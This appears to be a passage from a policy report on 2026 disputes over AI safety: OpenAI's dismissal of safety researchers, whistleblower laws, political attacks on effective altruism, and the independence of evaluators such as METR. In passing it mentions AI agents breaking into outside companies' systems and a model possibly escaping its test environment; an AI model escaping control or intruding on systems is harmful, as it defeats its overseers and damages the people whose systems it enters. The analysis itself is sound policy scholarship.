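The three also denied leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to The Information, a news site that had published an article about them on September 1. They worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify cutting back METR's access, and said current employees were now afraid to speak up. A few days earlier, a spokesman had said that OpenAI planned to expand its work with outside evaluators. Outsiders can check whether METR keeps its access, and that would be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than either side's statements.

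Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, took a middle position. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese technology article, reports his view that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the kind of information they allegedly mishandled matters a great deal. He is right that this missing detail matters. Passing details of an unreleased training method to a rival would justify dismissal, but the public should want researchers to tell an auditor about a failure it was hired to examine. OpenAI's phrase "mishandled sensitive information" could cover both. The company may have good reasons not to publish its evidence, which concerns personnel matters and trade secrets. It could still let the Foundation's safety committee or an outside lawyer review the evidence and say whether OpenAI fired the researchers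 for contact with METR.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays a report that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with outside researchers after removing sensitive material. Balesni describes taking similar precautions. Aschenbrenner had also sent the board a memo criticizing the company's security, but OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. The two cases suggest that OpenAI and some of its safety staff disagree about what they may discuss with outside researchers. Clearer written rules could prevent some of these disputes, even if both firings were justified.

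Achiam's own career is evidence that OpenAI does not punish all dissent. In October 2025 he publicly criticized the company for sending legal demands for documents to nonprofits that had opposed it. OpenAI defended the demands as an effort to learn who was funding the nonprofits. Achiam stayed at the company for another nine months. But he was a well-known employee commenting on facts that were already public, which is safer than disclosing something new.

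### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, left the company voluntarily. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, he wrote that its "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) collects passages from the essay that TechCrunch had quoted. Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing systems and improving safeguards when problems appear. He argued that this guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear plants or busy airports, where layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague who had experience keeping planes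 or reactors safe.

An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". He said it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, and that it was strengthening its test environments and monitoring. OpenAI had just paused training, so these measures answer part of Robinson's criticism, but they don't address his point about staff experience. Critics could also object that aviation's methods may not transfer well, because airlines understand what makes a flight safe far better than AI companies understand what makes a model safe.

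In explaining his resignation, Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. He did not accuse OpenAI of retaliating against him, and TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the three dismissals. If his account is accurate, a company could lose useful criticism without punishing anyone, and whistleblower protections would not help.

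He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. Some readers thought that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how much equity they hold or have sold. That would be useful information, though it wouldn't affect whether their criticism is true. Someone who still holds equity loses money if criticism lowers the company's value, and someone who has sold it can afford to speak.

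### Speaking through reporters

Many insiders avoid these risks by talking to journalists anonymously. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* tracked 30 cases of anonymous disclosure about AI between March 2025 and February 2026, and classed 16 as safety concerns. AIWI says these outnumbered all the named cases it had documented across nearly a decade. The group chose which cases to include, and its list ranges from unsafe chatbots to slow progress on building data centers, so the numbers don't measure how often insiders see danger.

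Some of these disclosures had clear effects. In August 2025 an anonymous Meta employee exposed an internal policy that allowed chatbots to engage children in "sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. In April 2025 eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said it had cut the time for safety evaluations from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

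Staff who raise concerns anonymously can also be identified. AIWI describes a report, from a single unnamed source, that OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents to find out who could have leaked information to the press. Companies are entitled to look for leaks of trade secrets, but a tool that compares a news story with employees' messages and documents would work just as well for identifying someone who had exposed a danger.

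### What the law now protects

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, named whistleblower protections as a key way to make AI development more transparent. California then passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The European Union already had a general whistleblower directive, which has expressly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. At the federal level, the United States has only a proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The table compares these with two companies' published commitments.

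| Law or policy | People covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees of developers of the most advanced models whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | A lawsuit, court orders and legal fees |
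| EU directive and AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The employer or the authorities; the public in some cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US proposal) | AI companies' employees; contractors too in the version attached to the defense bill | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | The employer, regulators, law enforcement or Congress | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
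| OpenAI's policy on raising concerns | Its staff | Suspected violations of law or company policy, including on safety | Managers, legal and personnel staff, or an anonymous hotline; it also recognizes the right to go to the authorities | The company's promise not to retaliate |
| Anthropic's scaling policy (October 2024 version) | Its staff | Possible breaches of the policy | The executive responsible for the policy, or the board if the report concerns that executive | The company's promise not to retaliate |

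SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The EU directive similarly makes the employer justify its action once the worker shows that they made a protected report and suffered harm. Under either rule, a company in a dispute like the one over the three researchers would have to give its reasons in court, if the law protected the report.

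SB 53 also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, to send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and to brief their directors at least quarterly.

The federal bill has support from both parties. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defense bill. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the defense bill gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, as Congress passes that bill every year. None of these measures had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress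 to set AI safety standards*, reports that Democrats will then take over the majority, so the bill's supporters may have to start again under new leaders.

### Dangers that break no law

The Right to Warn signatories' main complaint about the law still mostly holds. American protections for private-sector workers generally cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, cover only violations of law. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face incident as an example. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen that an OpenAI model might escape its test environment and had warned a government agency.

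SB 53 fills only part of this gap. A catastrophic risk under the act must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who expected a model to break into one company's servers would struggle to meet that standard. Beiermeister's reported concerns about children would probably not have met it either. The federal bill would protect warnings about smaller dangers if they were substantial and specific. That standard has applied to government employees for decades. Some employees would misuse a broader law or make honest mistakes, but the bill requires a reasonable belief, which courts have long experience judging.

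Employees can also use SB 53 to report that a company has broken its own published safety framework, which the largest developers must have and follow. This is useful only if the framework contains promises specific enough to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Many of the frameworks used phrases like "as appropriate" to leave important actions, such as pausing development, to the company's discretion. This wording makes it hard for an employee who thinks a pause is overdue to report a violation.

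The scoring treated speak-up culture, meaning a company's commitment to let staff raise concerns safely, as one part of risk governance. The median company scored 20 percent on risk governance overall, while a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 75 percent. That gap is larger than in any other area, and it suggests that most companies could improve quickly by adopting commitments a competitor has already made. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, which might give worried employees someone to approach outside the chain of command. However, the scores measure written commitments, not behavior, so they may overstate or understate how safely a company's staff can raise concerns.

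Trade secrecy also makes it harder to report dangers that break no law. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal argues for whistleblower protection as a counterweight to secrecy, because outsiders often cannot inspect software that a company owns. Federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An employee may have to reveal how a lawful training method works to explain why it is dangerous, and cannot rely on that immunity.

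None of the American measures in the table protects someone who goes to the press or writes a critical essay. If OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements were still in use, SB 53 would prevent the company from enforcing them against a safety employee for reporting a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, but not for publishing an opinion. Former staff are free to criticize OpenAI mainly because it gave up those terms under pressure.

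### Contractors and nonprofit staff

SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies use them to test models and review harmful conversations. It also does not protect a company's own engineers whose jobs do not include managing serious risks, even though they may be the first to see a problem. California's general whistleblower law covers those engineers, but only when they report legal violations. The EU directive protects nearly anyone who learns of a breach through work. But it operates through member states' laws, so a researcher fired by OpenAI in San Francisco probably could not use it to get their job back.

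People at AI safety nonprofits mostly fall outside SB 53 too, because it applies to organizations that train the most advanced models. They have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which differ by place. New York's law covers dangers to public health and safety as well as illegal acts, and extends to many independent contractors. British law protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and shows that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if no one has broken the law. It generally leaves out volunteers, who in AI safety have sat on panels, run local groups and served as trustees. The EU directive covers volunteers, but it generally requires private employers to set up an internal reporting channel only if they have at least 50 workers, and most AI safety nonprofits have fewer.

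Evaluators such as METR depend on developers for access to models. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people's jobs, so they offer no remedy to an evaluator that loses this access. Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbors that would protect outside evaluators from legal action for good-faith testing. A safe harbor would keep a developer from suing METR over an unwelcome report, but it would not oblige the developer to let METR test the next model.

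## Effects on credibility, funding and oversight work

AI safety organizations need other people's cooperation to oversee AI. A scandal might lead politicians to stop listening to them, donors to stop funding them, staff to leave, or AI companies to withdraw access. Employees might also start keeping quiet about mistakes. Any of these would weaken their oversight, but the evidence that scandals have had such effects is uneven and partly anecdotal.

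### Political standing

In September 2026, a resignation rather than a scandal set off the heaviest political attack on the field so far. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit on September 8. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that he announced it in a post warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Dario Amodei then published an essay on slowing AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk also supported the idea.

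The Trump administration opposes such limits and responded by attacking effective altruism (EA). *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that a Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said that organizations linked to EA were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose demands for regulation could make the United States less competitive. Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world "a hoax".

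The following week a memo against EA circulated in the White House. AFP, in an article carried by eNCA, called it "a White House memo", but *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House. The memo claims that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and prioritizes "shrimp over families", and it names Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network. Amodei has insisted that he is not a member, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology."

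Officials had reasons for this hostility unrelated to misconduct. They argued that AI safety policies would let China get ahead. The Pentagon had also quarreled with Anthropic earlier in the year, when the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. The administration would probably have fought Anthropic over these issues even if FTX had never existed.

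It is also unclear how much influence anyone lost because of the attacks. Months before the memo, White House officials advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump, and one of them explained to Curi and Caputo that "Dario's a little too weird". But by mid-October Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The White House was backing the use of evaluators while officials denounced the movement that many evaluators come from.

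### What the critics complain about

Critics had new misconduct to cite that month. Manifund revealed that it had hired Caroline Ellison on September 11, three days after Coxon resigned. Most critics still wrote about beliefs, money and policy. Sankar's *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026) compared people in EA who warn about AI to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) accused evaluators of political bias and likened them to the experts who once advised social media companies on disinformation. Its complaints about METR included the chief executive's support for open borders.

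An earlier Washington Examiner article, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), reported that Open Philanthropy had given $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to a Georgetown University research center, and that two of the center's staff then worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The newspaper acknowledged that these ties did not prove that donors had dictated policy. One of the officials, Benjamin Buchanan, replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

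In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had belonged to the EA movement before he worked on advanced AI, and cited a report that he had received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022. Goertzel conceded that the exact figure was "online gossip" and that Coxon's fears seemed sincere. If this account is right, it weakens the popular story of a programmer who became frightened by his own work. It does not affect Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believed, which two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon also left two months before his equity would have vested and said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

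Some writers led with misconduct. In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, Strom (2026) wrote that much of Anthropic's original funding came from a round that Bankman-Fried led. This is loosely true. FTX supplied most of a $580 million round in 2022, but Anthropic had raised $124 million the year before. Strom's comparison of Bankman-Fried's lobbying with Anthropic's may do more political damage. Bankman-Fried asked Congress to regulate cryptocurrency while he was defrauding his customers, so a company that asks for AI regulation now reminds some people of him. The resemblance is a reason to examine the proposed rules closely, but it is not evidence of fraud at Anthropic.

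Critics on the left have also used FTX. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, begins with the fraud and alleges that EA leaders misled the public about how modestly Bankman-Fried lived, though some of them may have believed the story they repeated. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, makes FTX one of two main examples of rich people using charity to excuse recklessness. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, mentions FTX's collapse at the start but mainly accuses the movement of justifying the hoarding of wealth.

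The memo, the Pentagon's statements, Sacks's charges and Duncan's essay bring the number of 2026 criticisms of EA or AI safety covered here to twelve. Misconduct is central to three (Strom, Torres and Duncan) and a leading example in Scharpf's. The memo, Goertzel and Gyauch-Lewis mention FTX more briefly, and the other five mostly concern ideology, funding or policy. The twelve are not a random sample, and another reader might classify one or two differently, but the FTX fraud comes up far more often than harassment or retaliation. Only Duncan's essay is largely about abuse within the community.

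A larger count also suggests that scandals were not driving the criticism. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected over 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. He names four: calling EA a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. None of these is about misconduct, although he also writes that critics were searching for "other reputational vulnerabilities". Every line of attack became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation, whereas criticism driven by scandals should have peaked after scandals.

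Tyler Johnston belongs to the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and publishes *Model Republic*, where the analysis appeared. He concluded that accounts connected to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups had generated and amplified much of the criticism. They included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. But he acknowledged that some heavy posters, among them Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known industry ties, and that a few critics on the left dismiss safety fears as industry hype. He also acknowledged that well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI and deserve skepticism too.

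Johnston searched for keywords and studied accounts that were already promoting the criticism, so his figures do not show how common it was among X users in general. Many people with similar interests can also post the same thing without coordinating. Stronger evidence of organization came in November, when Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* alleged that more than 80 influencers had probably received money to share articles favorable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not disclose any payment, but one did and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Even if every alleged payment was made, criticism from paid influencers, for example about FTX, could still be accurate.

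### Public concern about AI

The public still worries about AI despite distrust of the people who warn about it. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and writes that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the administration's campaign began. Johnston cites data from the polling firm Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI had gained more importance to the public in one week than in the past year.

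These figures do not show that the attacks backfired. AI agents had recently broken into outside companies' systems, and in the same weeks the heads of several AI companies said development might need to slow down and Coxon's post reached an enormous audience. Any of these could have raised concern enough to hide whatever effect the attacks had. Many of the people polled may also have known little about EA and nothing about its scandals.

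The polls did not cover who should oversee AI. Someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still not want METR, Anthropic or a charity with past ties to FTX to judge whether a model is safe. Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped launch effective altruism (EA), cites The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with EA's principles support it (Singer 2026, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*). This is closer to the question of trust than the polls are, and it is favorable to the movement. But people who know EA's principles are probably more sympathetic than average, and supporting effective charity is different from trusting an organization to inspect AI companies.

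### Funding

FTX's collapse is the clearest case of misconduct reducing funding for AI safety. Organizations lost grants they had expected, and Effective Ventures gave back $26.8 million. But the misconduct was a donor's fraud, which was also the source of the money, so the case does not show that donors leave when an AI safety organization mishandles a complaint.

In a survey of the effective altruism (EA) community that the research organization Rethink Priorities ran in December 2023 and January 2024, 2.5 percent of respondents said they had stopped donating (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers 2024, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*). Oxfam lost about 10 percent of its regular donors within months of its scandal. The comparison is rough because Oxfam counted canceled payments, while the EA survey relied on people who still cared enough to answer it. Small donors also matter less in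 a field that depends on a few large funders.

Large funders do not seem to have left. Coefficient Giving made a large grant to CEA in May 2024, four months after Effective Ventures published its findings on Owen Cotton-Barratt and the Community Health team. More money may come from Anthropic, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and whose co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to Scharpf. With fortunes growing this fast, total funding could rise even if scandals had put off many donors, so the totals are a poor measure of the funding lost to misconduct.

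Plentiful money from AI companies also raises doubts about evaluators' independence. Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that includes METR, share funders and exchange staff with one another and with the industry. Some of those funders own shares in the companies being evaluated. Moskovitz moved an Anthropic stake reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit personally from those shares, but the charity still has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

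### FrontierMath and an undisclosed funder

An organization can lose credibility over funding even when nobody has harassed, defrauded or punished anyone. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. At first, the best models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent. Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support for the benchmark only after that announcement.

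In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, but had promised verbally not to train its models on them.

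No evidence emerged that OpenAI broke this promise. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the score was genuine but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The model version, testing conditions and set of problems all differed from those in OpenAI's test, so the gap between the scores doesn't prove cheating. But readers who had assumed the first score came from an independent test lacked information they needed to judge it.

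Some of the mathematicians might have declined to help if they had known who was paying. Epoch took that choice away from them, much as Manifund did with users who dealt with "Carol". There is little sign of lasting damage, since AI companies kept reporting FrontierMath scores. Epoch's quick admission may have helped, as may the shortage of equally difficult tests.

### Recruitment and retention

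Rethink Priorities also measured how satisfied people were with the EA community, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average fell from 6.99 at the end of 2022, shortly after FTX collapsed, to 6.77 about a year later. But when respondents recalled how they had felt just after the collapse, they gave a number lower than 6.77, which would mean satisfaction had risen since then. Moss and colleagues think satisfaction may have reached its lowest point sometime after December 2022 and then improved, though not to its level before the collapse. That would fit with TIME's articles of February and March 2023 doing further damage, but the survey cannot separate their effect from that of other events that year.

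Among people who gave a reason for dissatisfaction, 18 percent said scandals were a very important one. Slightly more named the choice of causes (22 percent), leadership (20 percent), or justice, equity, inclusion and diversity (19 percent). Because these categories overlap, the 18 percent figure could understate how much misconduct mattered. For example, a woman who left a local group because its organizer harassed her might have chosen leadership or justice, equity, inclusion and diversity instead of scandals. In addition, 41 percent saw a leadership vacuum in EA, and 46 percent wanted the community to change more in response to FTX than it had.

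Behavior changed less than opinions. Over the previous year, 39 percent had become less engaged with EA and 29 percent more, but only 4.3 percent had stopped working on any EA projects. Another 31 percent had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. The name seems to have lost more support than the work, which also fits the efforts of Anthropic's leaders to distance themselves from it.

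Surveys of this kind miss most of the people who leave. In a hypothetical community of 1,000 members with an average satisfaction of 7, the average would rise to 7.4 if the 100 unhappiest members, who average 3, left. Measured satisfaction can therefore fall only slightly, or not at all, even when many people have left.

The evidence that misconduct has driven people away from AI safety is anecdotal. Frances left CEA after it mishandled her complaint, and the women who spoke to TIME and Bloomberg described good reasons for avoiding parts of the field, but nobody has counted how many people quit or turned down a job because of misconduct. There are signs of recovery. Zachary Robinson told AFP that EA was "on an up right now", pointing to attendance at its October conference in New York, though AFP gave no figure. Even record attendance would not show that experienced people had stayed, because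 newcomers could have replaced them.

### Access to AI companies

None of the cases examined here shows an AI company shutting out an evaluator because of misconduct at the evaluator. METR's recent experience suggests that companies give more weight to other factors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics were attacking some evaluators for their close ties to EA. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The most visible threat to METR's access came from OpenAI, which dismissed METR's technical contact there. OpenAI denied that the dismissal was about safety concerns or speaking out.

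A company chooses its evaluators, so it might tolerate one with a poor reputation if the relationship was useful. Some critics think METR is already too close to the companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is neither independent nor large enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosure does not remove them, as CEA's Community Health team learned when Julia Wise investigated a friend.

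The evaluators have tried to set rules for themselves. After Joe Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the AI Evaluator Forum sent him its independence standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) claims that the standard's checks on employment miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that it is too lenient about friends and family, and that it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also points out that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company. Written rules can close most of these gaps, but they cannot remove that incentive as long as companies decide whom to invite back.

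Anthropic recognizes part of this problem. It says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially, yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has few of the social ties that critics dislike in METR, but Anthropic also wants evaluators who know how tests of advanced models can mislead. Most people with that knowledge have worked at the AI companies or in the small community around them. If scandals made politicians refuse evaluators from that community, companies might be left with inspectors who seem more independent but find fewer problems. That has not happened yet, and Anthropic is using evaluators from both inside and outside it.

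### Finding mistakes inside organizations

Misconduct could also weaken oversight by discouraging employees from reporting problems. Someone who watches a colleague suffer for making a harassment complaint may decide not to report a flawed safety test to the same managers. Outsiders would find this effect the hardest to notice.

The evidence that an organization's handling of complaints affects whether its staff report technical errors is anecdotal, and most of it concerns complaints about people. An early Alameda employee, some of Ben Pace's sources and an anonymous commenter on Frances's post all described staying silent or planning to. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. Their claim is more relevant to detecting technical errors, but OpenAI disputes their account of why it fired them. No published survey appears to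 have asked employees of AI safety organizations whether they had ever withheld a worrying test result, or compared their answers with how their employers had handled complaints.

Some events of 2026 are evidence against this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, was one of the employees who publicly agreed with Coxon, so staff there could evidently endorse a frightening statement under their own names. But Hubinger was confirming a widely shared belief, and revealing a specific failure that managers wanted to hide would be much riskier. Insiders also saw critics search Coxon's history for grants within a week of his resignation, and some may have concluded that anyone with a past in EA should stay quiet.

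### Whether misconduct bears on claims about AI risk

Defenders of AI safety research often respond to scandals by arguing that misconduct is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because the soundness of an argument does not depend on who makes it. Goertzel, a harsh critic of effective altruism, partly agrees, writing that it would be unfair to blame the whole movement for Bankman-Fried's crimes.

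The opposing argument is that outsiders cannot examine everything and must often take someone's word. Anthropic says it cannot publish all its safety information because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the information to evaluators, who tell the public what they concluded. Ian Duncan argues that the community's history of abuse matters for a similar reason, since people from that community are now asking for public trust.

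Both arguments are right about different claims.

| Claim | What outsiders can check | How much misconduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| An argument that advanced AI could escape human control | The premises and the reasoning | Not at all |
| An experiment published with its data and code | Nearly everything, by repeating it | A little, until someone repeats it |
| A forecast based on personal judgment | The assumptions and the forecaster's record | Somewhat, if it reveals bad judgment |
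| An insider's report of what colleagues believe | Whether other insiders agree | A lot, if the insider has been dishonest |
| A test of an unreleased model | Only what the tester or the company publishes | A lot, if the tester has hidden or distorted facts |
| A promise to act on complaints and correct errors | How the organization acted before | It is direct evidence |

Coxon reported in his post that people at AI companies believe their work could kill everyone, and his colleagues' agreement makes that report credible. Whether their belief is correct depends on arguments and experiments, not on Coxon's honesty.

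Honesty matters especially for tests that nobody can repeat. Suppose that one in ten new models has a dangerous ability, and that a test detects it 80 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tester reports every result truthfully, a clean report reduces the chance of danger from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If the tester reports half of the bad results as clean, a clean report reduces the chance only to about 6 percent. If the tester reports all of them as clean, the chance stays at 10 percent.

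It is much harder to say how much a scandal should change anyone's estimate of such concealment. Burying a complaint is more relevant evidence than one employee's harassment of another, but nobody has measured how well it predicts hiding a test result. Critics also disagree about which way evaluators are biased. Gyges and Bak-Coleman fear that evaluators are too close to AI companies to deliver bad news, while the Foundation for Freedom Online accuses safety organizations of producing alarm to gain power. Outsiders could test the two charges separately by looking for dangers that evaluators missed and for false alarms.

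People disagree most about whether misconduct makes forecasts less credible. Soon after FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people who had failed to see a threat to their own funder deserved less confidence when they predicted threats to humanity. Professional investors with their own money at stake also missed the fraud, so the failure wasn't unique to EA. Cowen's argument applies better to the leaders who heard warnings about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, because they had information most investors lacked. But misjudging a friend's honesty is a different mistake from misjudging a technology, and other forecasters who never met Bankman-Fried have reached similar conclusions about AI.

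Organizations can also reduce how much the public has to take on trust. Epoch withheld some FrontierMath problems from OpenAI so that it could use them to check the company's scores. A second evaluator with different funders could similarly check METR's results by repeating a sample of its tests inside Anthropic and publishing any results that differed.
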